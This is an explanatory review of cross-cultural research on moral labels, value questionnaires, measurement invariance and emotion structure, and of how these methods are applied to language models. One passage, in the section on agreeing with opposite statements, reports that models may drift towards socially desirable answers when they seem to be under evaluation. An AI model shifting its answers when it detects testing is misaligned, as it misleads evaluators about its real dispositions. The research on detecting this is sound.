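*Culture and morality* (Wu, Ma-Kellams and colleagues, 2025) cites these percentages among its evidence that Confucian cultures are more inclined to treat personal connections and face-saving as moral concerns. Its other sources may support that claim, but how people use the label "immoral" isn't enough on its own. The paper also gives discrimination as an example of a harm that Westerners more often call immoral, but the difference for ethnic prejudice (65% against 55%) was not statistically significant.

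### Evidence for shared moral content

Studies that don't depend on the word "immoral" find much more agreement. In *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (2019), Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse searched anthropologists' accounts of 60 societies for moral views on seven kinds of cooperation. They predicted that people everywhere would approve of helping kin, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, respecting superiors, dividing disputed resources fairly and respecting property.

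Coders read 3,460 paragraphs and recorded whether each presented any of these as good or bad. They found 962 such judgements, and all but one were positive. The exception was about the Chuuk of Micronesia, who could admire someone for stealing openly from another person because it showed dominance. Seven other paragraphs described the Chuuk as approving of respect for property.

The researchers didn't find all seven values in every society. Respect for property appeared in 90% of societies, helping kin in 78%, bravery in 53% and fair division in only 15%. A value may be missing only because no anthropologist wrote about it, since societies described in more paragraphs also tended to have more of the seven. The almost complete lack of negative judgements is the stronger result, because coders were looking for them and disapproval of helping one's family would have been easy to notice.

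Curry and colleagues' results don't conflict with the Chinese findings, because the coders measured approval, not which wrong acts people call immoral. They counted "good", "right", "virtuous" and "a duty" alike, and a mere mention of "family loyalty" was enough for a positive score. Students in Beijing could all approve of respecting property and still disagree about whether to call theft *bu daode*. Curry and colleagues also couldn't measure how strongly people held each value or which values took priority, though they had the impression that societies differed on this.

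In a published comment on the study, the psychologist Paul Bloom objects that people also moralise matters unrelated to cooperation, such as sex and the treatment of the dead. The philosopher David Wong adds that Confucian tradition values ritual partly for how gracefully people perform it. Curry and colleagues reply that only people's cooperative goals are moral. This reply defines morality by theory, and is little evidence of where Chinese or English speakers draw its boundary. Buchtel sees less of a conflict, and favours an account in which a society may moralise bad manners because self-discipline helps people to cooperate.

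A later study covered 256 societies, but its evidence is weaker. Alfano, Cheong and Curry (2024), in *Moral universals*, compiled lists of English words for each value, such as "clan" for family and "ownership" for property, and used a program to count those words in 9,653 paragraphs about ethics. They estimated that each value was present in 74% to 90% of the societies, except fairness, which was present in 47%.

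The program greatly overcounted. In the 60 societies that people had already coded by hand, it found fairness in 58% of societies and family values in 579 paragraphs, compared with 15% and 138 for the human coders. It also can't distinguish approval from disapproval, so "helping your family is good" and "helping your family is bad" get the same score. Word counts were similar in the other 196 societies, which suggests that the original 60 weren't unusual. Alfano and colleagues also read some of the paragraphs and found apparent exceptions. The !Kung San of southern Africa, for example, attach no value to fighting and have no ideal of aggressive bravery.

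People's own judgements provide more direct evidence. *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) draws on 70,000 responses in ten languages to dilemmas about sacrificing one life to save several. The same broad pattern of preferences appeared in every country, though its strength varied considerably. The supplement by Curry and colleagues also describes a survey in six countries, including India, Iran and the United States, that found general agreement on how offences rank and how much punishment they deserve. China wasn't one of the six, so the survey supports the idea of a shared ranking but didn't test it where the word "immoral" causes the most trouble.

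### Asking a model whether an act is immoral

The 26 acts give a rough idea of how much the choice of population could affect a model's test score. Suppose the answer key uses the most common of the three labels for each act. Switching from the Western students' key to the Beijing students' key would change 11 of the 26 answers. A model that matched the Western key on every act would therefore score 58% on the Beijing key.

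Some of those changes could come from differences between samples. Replacing the Beijing sample with the third study's mainland participants would change three answers, including the one for killing, which 52% of the mainland participants called immoral. But comparing the Americans and the mainland Chinese in that study again gives 11 changes, so sampling can't account for most of them. The number of changes also depends on which acts are tested. The list deliberately included the examples most typical of each city, and a test made up mainly of serious crimes would produce fewer changes. Stealing, corruption and intentionally hurting someone were labeled "immoral" in every group.

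Most of the disagreement disappears if both "immoral" and "wrong, but immoral isn't the best word" count as "wrong". At most two answers then differ, those for talking loudly in public and for casual sex with many people. Western students most often called both not wrong at all. The same model would then score at least 92% on the Beijing key. People might answer differently if they were given only two options, but the size of the change suggests that much of the 58% reflected the word "immoral" rather than a different view of right and wrong.

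An evaluator who wants to know what a model condemns should therefore ask whether an act is acceptable, how serious it is, or which of two acts is worse. Some early tests used similar questions, such as "Should I…?" and "Is it okay to…?" in *The Moral Choice Machine* (Schramowski, Turan and colleagues, 2020). These also need careful translation, but they don't require the model to separate immoral acts from other wrongs. To test whether a model uses *bu daode* as mainland speakers do, an evaluator should keep the original question and use an answer key from mainland speakers. Anyone who trains a reward model on such labels faces the same choice.

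No version of the question shows how a model will behave. A model that says in Chinese that killing is wrong but not *bu daode* may still refuse every request to help with a murder, while a model that calls killing immoral in both languages may help with some. The students' answers don't show how they behave either, since nobody checked whether those who called littering immoral littered less.

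## Value questionnaires given to people and to language models

A value questionnaire infers a value from answers to several items, so it depends less on any one word than asking people which acts are "immoral" does. However, the items must belong together in every population that answers them. Researchers now give the same questionnaires to language models, whose answers may not reflect anything stable enough to call a value.

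### The structure that each questionnaire assumes

In 1992, the psychologist Shalom Schwartz proposed that people across cultures recognise ten basic values: power, achievement, hedonism, stimulation, self-direction, universalism, benevolence, tradition, conformity and security. *Bringing Values Back In* (Davidov, Schmidt and Schwartz, 2008) explains that he arranged them in a circle according to whether pursuing one value helps or hinders another. Achievement is next to power because success tends to raise a person's status. Both are across from benevolence because someone intent on success may neglect people who need help.

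Schwartz's circle of ten values is a hypothesis about concept structure. It specifies which values people should treat as close and which as opposed, but it doesn't require people to rank the values alike. A population that prizes tradition and one that prizes new experiences could both see the two values as opposed. Schwartz regards the number ten as a convenience, like the number of colours we name in a spectrum, and items from neighbouring values often mix in practice.

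The short version of Schwartz's questionnaire describes 21 people. One is a woman who likes to think up new ideas and do things her own way. Respondents rate how much she is like them on a six-point scale, and a high rating counts towards self-direction. Universalism has three of these descriptions, and every other value has two.

The Moral Foundations Questionnaire assumes separate clusters instead of a circle. The original version had five: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. In 2023, the psychologist Mohammad Atari and colleagues used data from 25 populations to revise it, and split fairness into equality and proportionality, the idea that rewards should match contributions. If one member of a team did most of the work, equal pay satisfies equality but violates proportionality, so a single fairness score could hide a disagreement about what is fair. The split shows which items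 go together, but doesn't by itself make average scores comparable between countries.

The World Values Survey has questioned people around the world since 1981. The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel summarise its answers on a map with two axes, one from survival to self-expression and the other from traditional to secular-rational values. Welzel later built an index of "emancipative values" from 12 items. Sokolov (2018), in *The Index of Emancipative Values*, describes its four components:

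- autonomy, such as whether children should learn independence
- choice, which covers the acceptability of divorce, abortion and homosexuality
- equality between men and women
- voice, such as the priority people give to free speech

The theory behind the index assumes that these values mean the same thing in every country, but that people hold them more or less strongly because their countries have different histories.

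### When equal answers mean equal values

Researchers usually check such assumptions with a model in which an underlying trait produces each answer:

answer = intercept + loading × trait + error

The trait might be how much a person values tradition. The loading is how far the answer rises when the trait rises by one unit. The intercept is the expected answer from someone whose trait is zero, and the error covers everything else that affects the answer. A questionnaire has measurement invariance if its items measure the same thing in the same way in each group. There are three levels of it:

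- Configural invariance means that the same items measure the same traits in every population.
- Metric invariance means that the loadings are also equal. Researchers can then compare how a value relates to other things, such as age or voting.
- Scalar invariance means that the intercepts are equal too. Researchers need this level to compare averages.

Suppose two populations value tradition equally, with an average of 3, and an item about family customs has a loading of 0.8 in both. The intercept is 1 in the first population but 1.6 in the second, perhaps because the translation uses a milder word that is easier to agree with. The average answers are 1 + 0.8 × 3 = 3.4 and 1.6 + 0.8 × 3 = 4.0, so the second population looks more traditional even though it isn't. Unequal intercepts can also hide a real difference. If the second population valued tradition less, with an average of 2.25, the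 average answer would be 3.4 in both.

Configural and metric invariance are the levels most relevant to concept structure. If keeping family customs expresses tradition in one population and benevolence in another, a questionnaire item about those customs will have different loadings in each. Unequal intercepts may have more mundane causes, such as the wording of a translation.

The tests can also miss a rating habit entirely. If people in one population add half a point to every answer, the statistical model may count this as a higher level of the trait, because all the items rise together. Users of Schwartz's questionnaire correct for this by subtracting each person's average answer across all items, which leaves only that person's relative priorities.

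### The dispute over invariance

Schwartz's short questionnaire works fairly well in Europe. Davidov and his co-authors tested it on 39,596 people in 19 European countries and Israel, and found configural and metric invariance across all 20, but scalar invariance only within some subsets. Researchers can therefore compare how tradition relates to religion or age across all 20 countries, but can't rank them all by how much people value tradition. Earlier versions of the questionnaire produced the same circular pattern in samples from 67 nations, though without strict tests of invariance.

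The World Values Survey scales do worse. In 2016, José Alemán and Dwayne Woods concluded that for the most part they were comparable only among a few Western post-industrial societies. Sokolov points out that this test used a modified version of the emancipative index and covered only four of Welzel's ten cultural zones, with just one country in each of three zones. He therefore tested the full index in all ten zones, and it failed even configural invariance. In every zone, at least one item's loading was negative, below 0.3 or not statistically significant.

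"Choice" was the exception. Sokolov found that its three items were comparable across all the countries in the survey, using a less strict test that allows small differences between countries. People disagree sharply about whether homosexuality and abortion are acceptable, but their answers to the three items seem to be related to one another in much the same way in every country surveyed.

Welzel and Inglehart reply that such tests are too strict. The tests assume that answers reflect one underlying trait and should therefore rise and fall together. Welzel and Inglehart see their index as more like a cost-of-living index, which combines prices that needn't rise together. They also say that their index describes societies, and that some value patterns exist only in groups. In a response that Rudnev (2016) published as *Christian Welzel addresses my criticism*, Welzel argues that a measure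 should be judged by its "external linkages", meaning how well it predicts the things it should.

Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues (2021), in *Non-Invariance?*, add that invariance can fail through simple arithmetic. Suppose half the people in one country accept divorce, 5% accept homosexuality, and everyone who accepts homosexuality also accepts divorce. The correlation between the two yes-or-no answers is only 0.23, even if a single attitude produces both. In a second country, where half the people accept both and the rest accept neither, the correlation is 1. The items could mean the same thing in both countries and still have very different loadings.

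That is a good reason not to read every failed test as a difference in meaning. It probably explains less of Sokolov's result, because he used a method designed for answers in ordered categories, and because lopsided answers alone shouldn't turn a positive loading negative. Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues, in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research*, object that Welzel's team gives too little theoretical reason for treating values like a price index. Welzel's team replied in *Against the Mainstream* with a mathematical proof that the arithmetic alone can make a test fail, but the proof doesn't show how often this happens.

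Sokolov also objects to relying on external linkages. A score that combines several values may predict democracy well because one of those values does, and the total doesn't show which one. This may not matter much for predicting which countries are democratic, but it matters a great deal for saying what a particular respondent values.

### From a survey question to a point on a map

When these questions are given to a language model, "values" may not mean the same thing for the model as for a person. *Large language model psychometrics* (Ye, Jin and colleagues, 2025) calls this the problem of construct equivalence. It is a form of the invariance question, with people as one group and models as the other.

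In *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, Nguyen and Ahmad (2026) placed language models on the Inglehart-Welzel map using ten questions, including how happy the respondent is, how important God is and whether abortion is justifiable. For the abortion question, they told the model to answer as an average human being, then gave it the question and a ten-point scale and asked for only a number. A program extracted the number and combined it with the answers to the other nine questions.

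Nguyen and Ahmad calculated the weights for combining the answers by applying principal component analysis to people's average answers in 88 countries. This method finds the weighted combinations of answers on which the countries differ most. The first two combinations become the axes after rescaling. The horizontal position is *x* = 1.81 × *score* + 0.38, so a score of 1.5 puts a model at about 3.1, well towards self-expression. A model that refuses to answer even one of the ten questions is not given a position.

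Ten of the 12 models received a position on the map, and all ten, including four from Chinese developers, were in the self-expressive half. This agrees with earlier research by Yan Tao and colleagues, who found that OpenAI's GPT models were closest to English-speaking and Protestant European countries.

The dispute over invariance affects what a model's position on a value scale means. Welzel and Inglehart defend their scales partly on the grounds that the scales describe whole societies. But a model supplies one set of answers, or several slightly different sets, so there is no population whose average could reveal a pattern that individuals lack. Accepting their defence for countries therefore gives little reason to extend it to models.

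### How much of a position is noise

Before asking whether the map is fair to different cultures, one can ask whether a model stays in the same place on it. Nguyen and Ahmad measured three kinds of variation for each model and question. The first is how much the answer changes when only the random seed changes, over ten runs of the same prompt. The second is how much it changes across 30 prompts that combine three tones with ten descriptions of the respondent, such as "a typical person". The third, which they call the cultural signal, is how much the models' average answers differ from one another. They then calculated:

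noise-to-signal ratio = (seed variation + prompt variation) / variation between models

A question fails for a model if the ratio is above 1. Suppose one model's answers have a standard deviation of 0.4 across seeds and 0.8 across prompts, while the models' averages have a standard deviation of 1. The ratio is (0.4 + 0.8) / 1 = 1.2, so the question fails for that model.

Of the 117 combinations of model and question with enough answers, 49 (42%) failed. The worst ratio was 5.56. The abortion question failed for 55% of the models that answered it, and the question about respect for authority failed for 33%. GPT-4o failed on six of the ten questions, but the smaller GPT-4o-mini failed on only two. A friendly or combative tone moved Mistral-7B by up to 2.4 units on the map, comparable to the distance between some countries, but moved Qwen2.5-3B by no more than 0.11.

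The 42% figure depends on how strict the formula is. Nguyen and Ahmad add the two kinds of noise, which they call conservative. If the two are independent, the usual method is to take the square root of the sum of their squares. In the invented example, that gives a ratio of 0.89, and the question passes. Most of the 12 models were small or fairly old, so the failure rate may not hold for the best current systems.

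"Cultural signal" is also a misleading name for differences between models. If all 12 models consistently gave the answer typical of Sweden, they would clearly resemble Swedes, but they would differ so little from each other that even slight noise would make the question fail the test. The ratio tests only whether a question can distinguish between models. Checking whether a model resembles one country more than another requires comparing the noise with the differences between countries, and the shifts caused by tone are better evidence for that.

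Refusals cause a different problem, because a model may refuse the questions that are most comparable across countries. Llama3.1-8B refused the questions on homosexuality and abortion under all 30 prompts, and AceGPT-7B, which its developers trained for Arabic speakers, refused the one on national pride. The homosexuality and abortion questions make up most of "choice", the only component that Sokolov found comparable across countries.

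### Agreeing with opposite statements

A model can also give stable answers that have little to do with the content of the items. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, tested 56 models with 29 measures of personality and attitudes to risk. They looked for response bias, a tendency to favour one end of the scale or one labelled option regardless of the item's content.

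Their test uses items that run in opposite directions. An anxious person should agree with "I worry about things", a forward item for neuroticism, and disagree with "I keep my cool", a reverse item. In their model, the average answers are:

forward average = trait + bias

reverse average = 2 × midpoint − trait + bias

On a five-point scale with a midpoint of 3, a respondent with a neuroticism level of 4 and no bias toward agreeing averages 4 on forward items and 2 on reverse ones. A respondent with a level of 3 and a one-point bias toward agreeing averages 4 on both. A questionnaire with only forward items would give both respondents the same neuroticism score.

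The two averages should correlate negatively across respondents if respondents differ mainly in the trait, and positively if they differ mainly in bias. Meyer and her co-authors compared the models with 20,993 people who had answered the same 300 personality items.

| Trait | Correlation in people | Correlation in models |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | −0.73 | 0.73 |
| Conscientiousness | −0.74 | 0.64 |
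| Extraversion | −0.75 | 0.81 |
| Agreeableness | −0.69 | 0.61 |
| Neuroticism | −0.82 | 0.68 |

Under this statistical model, bias accounts for a share of the differences between respondents equal to (1 + correlation) / 2. For neuroticism, that share is 84% among the language models and 9% among people. Five of the 56 language models gave every item the same number, but excluding them didn't change the sign of any correlation. The ten proprietary models were less biased than the others but, on the whole, still more biased than people.

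These shares describe differences between models, so they would also be high if the models had nearly identical traits. The effect on questionnaires is harder to dismiss because, across the 29 measures, the models' answers were less consistent the more evenly a measure mixed forward and reverse items (correlation −0.95). Measures with few or no reverse items produced consistency that psychologists normally take as evidence of a trait, but consistency fell to about zero on balanced measures.

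None of the 29 instruments measured values, and Meyer and her co-authors leave open whether their result extends to them. Some value scales look vulnerable to a bias toward high numbers. The three "choice" items all run from "never justifiable" to "always justifiable", so a model with that bias would look liberal on all of them. Schwartz's portraits have no reverse items either, but subtracting a model's average answer from each of its answers would remove a bias that affects every item equally. A model that says every portrait is very much like it would then show no priorities, which is less misleading than a high score on all ten values.

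Reverse items can't detect every false profile. Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026) report in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* that models can drift towards socially preferred answers when they seem to be under evaluation. Such a model would reject "I worry about things" and accept "I keep my cool", as a calm person would. Models may also reproduce value profiles from the scientific literature in their training data, according to *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025).

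Models can also often identify what a questionnaire measures. In *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025), models identified the value or personality trait that established items measure with average scores of 0.69 to 0.83, where 1 is perfect. For everyday scenarios that measure the same things less obviously, they scored 0.05 to 0.11, which is close to chance. Consistent answers to the established items may therefore show only that a model recognises which items belong together.

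### Scenarios with two acceptable choices

One response to these problems is to ask for decisions instead of self-descriptions. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) tests 20 models on 224 short scenarios, each with two defensible options, neither of which is scored as correct. One option is more secular or more emancipative than the other, and a model's score is the share of times it chooses that option. The scenarios cover seven themes, such as family and work, and put the model in four roles, such as adviser or judge of someone else's behaviour.

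The models' scores varied with the role. On average, they chose the secular or emancipative option 80% of the time when judging another person and 57% when acting as a user's agent. Their rankings were more stable, agreeing across themes, roles, languages and sampling temperatures more than chance would explain. Didenko and colleagues conclude that the benchmark can compare models even though the scores depend on how the questions are posed.

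The models' rankings were more stable across languages than across roles. For the 11 models that also answered in Russian, the English and Russian rankings correlated at 0.90 on the emancipative axis and 0.79 on the secular one. The average correlations between roles were 0.65 and 0.35, respectively. T-Lite, for example, ranked nineteenth of 20 on the emancipative axis in one role and fourth in another.

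Didenko and colleagues argue that the forward-and-reverse test doesn't apply to their scenarios, because the options aren't opposite statements on a scale with a midpoint. They accept the wider warning that an unbalanced layout can create a false profile. Their own layout is very unbalanced. The secular or emancipative option came second in 129 (91.5%) of the 141 items where they could identify it automatically, and they kept the order of the options fixed.

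This weakens the evidence from rankings, because models that differ in how often they choose the second option would also produce stable rankings. Suppose two models ignore the scenarios entirely, and one chooses the second option 60% of the time and the other 45%. If the same imbalance holds for all the items, they will score about 58% and 46% respectively on every theme and in both languages. Didenko and colleagues mention a pilot that found no substantial effect of order, but they have no record of how many items or models it used. They plan to repeat the test with the options reversed, which would show whether option order explains the rankings.

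The Russian results are also limited as evidence about culture. Gemini 2.5 Flash generated the scenarios in English, they were then translated into Russian, and no people have answered them in either language. Translation barely changed the models' choices, but that doesn't show whether Russian speakers would see the same option as the emancipative one.

### Which Europeans a model resembles

The studies of maps and scenarios treat culture as a property of countries. In *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026) compared ten models' answers with those of 50,116 respondents to the European Social Survey in 29 European countries and Israel. They asked whether a person's country or other social traits better explain how closely a model's answers match that person's.

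For each question, they divided the distance between the person's answer and the model's by the number of possible answers, and subtracted the result from 1. If the person answers 8 on a scale from 0 to 10 and the model answers 5, the score is 1 − 3/11, or 0.73. The person's alignment score is the average of these scores over all the questions.

The models' answers were closest to those of Swedes and furthest from those of Bulgarians, with a gap of 0.09. The widest gap for any single social trait was 0.05, between Protestants and Muslims. People with more education and more comfortable incomes also resembled the models more. When Wightman and colleagues reweighted the countries to give them similar social make-ups, the differences between countries hardly changed.

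Country alone explained 7% to 28% of the variation in individual scores, depending on the model. That was at least as much as all 15 social traits together. Country and traits combined explained 28% to 43%, so most of the variation was among people of the same country and similar background.

Country mattered much less for most models when Wightman and colleagues used only the 21 Schwartz portraits. The full set of questions also covers climate change, European unification and the rights of gay couples. A country's politics and media may influence opinions on those subjects more than whether people value creativity or security. A finding that a model favours one nationality can therefore depend on whether researchers count opinions about current issues as values.

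The alignment score also rewards moderate answers. If three people answer 2, 5 and 8, a model that always answers 5 averages 0.82, while a model that always answers 8 averages 0.73. Claude Opus 4.7 and Mistral Large tended to choose the midpoint and had the two highest averages on the questions that all the models answered. Wightman and colleagues found that extreme answering didn't explain the main differences between groups, though it may contribute to the results for these two models.

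Comparing raw answers across countries also requires something close to scalar invariance. Even for the Schwartz portraits, Davidov and his co-authors found this only in subsets of countries. Wightman and colleagues think the concepts are stable enough across Europe. That is reasonable for the structure of the Schwartz values, but the evidence they cite doesn't establish it for the other questions. Some of the gap between Sweden and Bulgaria could come from differences in how people use the scales.

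### Failures that need a second culture

Most of these failures would occur even if all human populations had the same concepts. A different random seed or a combative prompt would still change a model's answers, and models could still favour high numbers or second options, refuse to discuss abortion, or recognise a famous questionnaire. Evaluators can reduce several of these problems without learning anything about other populations, by varying the prompts, adding reverse items and swapping the order of options.

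The gap between Swedes and Bulgarians can arise between two cultures that share the same concept structure. If Swedes and Bulgarians understand a question about adoption by gay couples in the same way but answer it differently, they differ in their level of approval. A model that sides with the Swedes then has a real bias towards one population's opinions, and the questionnaire has measured that bias correctly.

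Concept structure matters when the same answer is evidence of different values in different populations. Sokolov's failed loadings are the best sign that this happens, though arithmetic may explain some of them. Newer tests that avoid questionnaires carry the same risk. In *Value Portrait* (Han, Choi and colleagues, 2025), 681 people rated how similar replies to requests for advice were to their own thoughts, and also completed Schwartz's 21 portraits. A reply became a measure of benevolence, for example, if people who value benevolence tended to identify with it. Then 44 language models rated the same replies.

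With this method, researchers don't have to guess which value a text expresses, but the links between texts and values hold only for the people who supplied the data. A reply that tells a daughter to move home and care for her father might appeal to people who value benevolence in one population and to people who value conformity in another. A model that endorses the reply would then score higher on benevolence or on conformity depending on which population's data were used.

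Some of the links between replies and values may not hold even for the original raters. Han and colleagues had about 46 raters per reply and kept correlations that were statistically significant and above 0.3 in absolute value. They tested 520 replies against ten values, and 549 of the 5,200 correlations met both criteria. If none of the links were real, roughly 220 would have met them by chance. A second population could therefore produce a different set of links without having different concepts, so a fair comparison would also need a new sample from the original population.

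To isolate the effect of concept structure, an evaluator could score the same model answers with loadings from one population and then another. Any change in the result would come from the scoring. None of these studies of language models did this.

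## Which emotion structure language models contain

A language model's answers to a questionnaire may reveal little about how it relates emotions to one another internally. Researchers can study those relationships by examining the numbers the model computes as it processes emotion words. Some recent models relate emotions slightly differently in different languages, though English still has an outsized influence. It is much less certain that these internal differences affect the models' answers.

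### Reading a map from a model

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, every token has an activation, a list of numbers (often several thousand) that later layers use. The activation for "frustrated" depends on the preceding words, so it differs between a story about a jammed printer and one about a failed visa application.

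Ries and colleagues used personal stories from sites such as Reddit and YouTube in which writers named their own feelings. They took the 200 most common emotion terms in each of English, French, Spanish and Mandarin, with up to 20 passages per term. To find what a term's activations had in common, they averaged them over its passages, which gave one vector, or list of numbers, for each layer.

Researchers usually compare two vectors by their cosine similarity:

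cosine similarity = (**a** · **b**) / (|**a**| × |**b**|)

The top of the fraction multiplies the matching numbers in the two vectors and adds up the results. The bottom multiplies the vectors' lengths. The similarity is 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

A few very large activation values can dominate the cosine similarity between two terms. If "grief" is (100, 1) and "joy" is (100, −1), their similarity is 0.9998, so they look almost identical. Subtracting their average, (100, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), whose similarity is −1. Ries and colleagues therefore subtracted the average activation and divided each position by its standard deviation before comparing terms.

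The similarities form a network, which an algorithm can divide into communities as it does with a network of shared words. Researchers can instead train a probe, a small statistical model that predicts something from the activations, such as how pleasant people find a word. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the language model uses it.

The map also depends heavily on the procedure used to extract it. In *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models*, Jeong (2026) compared two maps of the same model, one from passages given to the model and one from text it generated. The two maps correlated at only 0.09 for Mistral 7B and 0.36 for Llama 3.1 8B. When Jeong used a single procedure, the maps correlated at 0.74 to 0.92 across five families of small models. Two studies that extract their maps differently could therefore disagree about a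 language even if they used the same models.

### The same feelings in four languages

Ries and colleagues made their maps from Qwen3 and Ministral 3, which each have about 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and Gemma 3, which has 12 billion. They compared the maps with the colexification networks for Indo-European and Sino-Tibetan, the family that includes Mandarin.

They first matched their terms to the 24 concepts in those networks, counting "annoyed", "furious" and "irritated" as "anger", for example. They then measured fit as the average similarity between terms whose concepts share a community, minus the average similarity between terms whose concepts don't. If those averages were 0.40 and 0.25, the fit would be 0.15. A language leans towards the Indo-European network if it fits that network better than the Sino-Tibetan one.

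English, French and Spanish leaned that way more than Mandarin did in all three models. The difference was statistically significant in each model when compared with results from shuffled community labels (Qwen3, *p* = 0.011; Ministral 3, *p* = 0.031; Gemma 3, *p* = 0.011).

This is fairly modest evidence that the models picked up some groupings specific to a language or family. The test is relative, so Mandarin could fit the Indo-European network better than its own and still produce this result, as long as the European languages favored the Indo-European network by a larger margin. The three *p*-values come from the same stories and networks, so they aren't independent confirmations. Matching each Mandarin term to an English-labelled concept also required judgment.

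The neighbours of a single word are easier to interpret. These are the five terms closest to "frustrated" in Qwen3, with the French and Spanish ones in translation:

| English "frustrated" | French *frustré* | Spanish *frustrado* |
|---|---|---|
| annoyed | offended | discouraged |
| irritated | irritated | desperate |
| upset | disappointed | distressed |
| angry | helpless | annoyed |
| furious | furious | disappointed |

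Ries and colleagues conclude that the models match human evidence that the English word is closer to anger than its French and Spanish counterparts are. The Spanish results support this conclusion well, because "angry" is among the five nearest English terms in every model, while neither "angry" nor "furious" is among the five nearest Spanish terms in any model. The French results give weaker support, because "furious" and "irritated" are among the five nearest French terms in all three models.

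Their second example, pride, is weaker still. They expected the Mandarin word to have negative neighbours because Mandarin speakers have a more mixed view of pride. In Gemma 3 its neighbours do include "ashamed" and "guilty", but in Ministral 3 "ashamed" is a neighbour of both the English and the Mandarin word. In Qwen3 the only possibly negative Mandarin neighbour is *jiao'ao*, which can mean either "proud" or "arrogant". Closeness to "ashamed" also needn't mean that pride is unpleasant, since people feel both when others are judging them.

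The researchers also put all 800 terms in one network. At first the words grouped largely by language. After the researchers removed the similarity that comes just from belonging to the same language, 61% to 81% of translation pairs fell in the same community in the middle layers, compared with 16% to 21% expected by chance. This looks more like evidence of a shared structure than of the language-specific relationships Ries and colleagues see in it. Even the difference over frustration disappears at this level of detail, as one community in Qwen3 contains the words for "angry", "frustrated" and "sad" in English, French and Spanish.

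### French and Spanish words with English ratings

Ries and colleagues also trained probes to predict valence and arousal from activations. Because a probe with enough training data can memorise almost anything, they measured how many bits it would take to send the ratings to someone using the probe's predictions. The sender transmits the ratings in batches. After each batch, the sender and receiver both retrain the same probe on all the ratings sent so far, so the sender only has to transmit corrections to its predictions for the next batch. The fewer bits the corrections take, the easier it is to recover the ratings from the activations.

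Valence was easier to recover than arousal in every model. In Ministral 3, whose training emphasised European languages, valence was harder to recover in Mandarin than in the other languages. In the other two models, it was about as easy to recover in Mandarin as in French and Spanish.

The researchers then kept the French and Spanish activations but replaced each word's rating with the ratings of its English translations. They calculated how much of the gap with English the swap closed. Suppose the compression score is 2.0 for English, 1.0 for Spanish words with Spanish ratings and 1.4 for Spanish words with English ratings. The English ratings would close (1.4 − 1.0) / (2.0 − 1.0), or 40%, of the gap.

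For French and Spanish valence, the English ratings worked better than the original ones. For Mandarin, they made almost no difference in Ministral 3 and generally worsened the results in Qwen3. Ries and colleagues infer that the models encode an English-centred valence for French and Spanish words more clearly than the valence native speakers give them.

The French result can't support that conclusion, because the French ratings came from an automatically generated collection of two million words rather than directly from native speakers. They also vary very little, with a standard deviation of 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.35 for English. The Spanish ratings come from native speakers, so that result deserves more weight. But the researchers averaged the ratings of several possible English translations, which may have smoothed out errors and made those averages easier to predict.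 Averaging the Spanish ratings of near-synonyms in the same way would make the comparison fairer.

### The pull of English in earlier models

The suspicion that multilingual models rely on English goes back at least to Havaldar, Rai and colleagues' *Multilingual Language Models are not Multicultural* (2023). They compared XLM-RoBERTa, a model trained on many languages, with similar models each trained on only one. For each of 271 emotions, they measured its distance to all the others in English and in a second language, then correlated the two sets of distances.

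| Language compared with English | Separate one-language models | One multilingual model |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 0.222 | 0.628 |
| Chinese | 0.213 | 0.437 |
| Japanese | 0.055 | 0.485 |

English changed less than the other languages. Its distances in the English-only model correlated at 0.758 with those in XLM-RoBERTa, while the correlations for the other three languages were between 0.318 and 0.378. Havaldar and colleagues concluded that training on many languages together had anchored the others to English.

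But the one-language models may be a poor standard for judging what the multilingual model lost. English and Japanese speakers' own ratings of how similar emotions are agree far more than the one-language models do, whose correlation is only 0.055. The measures differ, but the multilingual model's correlation of 0.485 is probably higher partly because its Japanese map is closer to how Japanese speakers relate emotions, as well as to how English speakers do. The one-language models also came from different developers and learned from different texts, which could lower the agreement between them for reasons unrelated to culture.

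Havaldar and colleagues machine-translated short English phrases such as "I feel joy", and the 271 English emotions became only 210 distinct ones in Chinese. The translation therefore erased some English distinctions. Because the list started in English, it could also hide Chinese distinctions that English lacks.

By 2026, Ries and colleagues had detected language-specific groupings in three newer models, whereas the 2023 paper had emphasised the loss of such groupings. Better models may explain part of this change, but Ries and colleagues also used stories that people had written in each language, which give a model far more context than a translated phrase. Repeating the 2023 test on the 2026 models would show how much of the change came from the models and how much from the stories. The influence of English persists, at least if the Spanish valence result holds up.

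### Steering with emotion vectors

Maps and probes describe a model's activations but don't show whether those activations affect what it writes. Researchers test this by steering, which means adding an emotion's vector to the activations while the model is writing and seeing whether the text changes.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *AI shares emotion with humans across languages and cultures*, did this with Gemma 2 (9 billion parameters) and Llama 3 (8 billion) in English and Chinese. They first used a sparse autoencoder, a program that rewrites each activation as a few "features" from a dictionary of thousands. For each of 26 emotions, they collected the features activated by up to ten related words.

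The researchers then predicted people's valence and arousal ratings of 13,915 English and 11,310 Chinese words. Features shared by the English and Chinese emotion sets predicted the ratings about as well as the whole dictionary did, and better than features in neither set. Predictions were better for valence than for arousal, and better within a language than when the researchers trained on one language and tested on the other.

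Those results support a common core with some differences between the languages, though the core isn't very specific to emotion. In one version with a dictionary of about 16,000 features, 8,249 counted as emotional in English and 7,947 in Chinese, or roughly half in each language. Because the analysis used the same 26 categories for both languages, it couldn't have found a Chinese category that English lacks. The weaker predictions between languages could reflect real differences in how people rate words, or just differences in how well the models process English and Chinese.

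Steering worked for the six emotions the researchers tested most carefully. They asked the models to write sentences about 400 neutral words, such as "conduct". The more strongly they steered towards fear, for example, the more fearful a separate classifier rated the sentences. This shows that the vectors affect what the models write, but not that a difference between the English and Chinese vectors for fear has any effect. Testing that would require steering Chinese text with the English vector and comparing the results.

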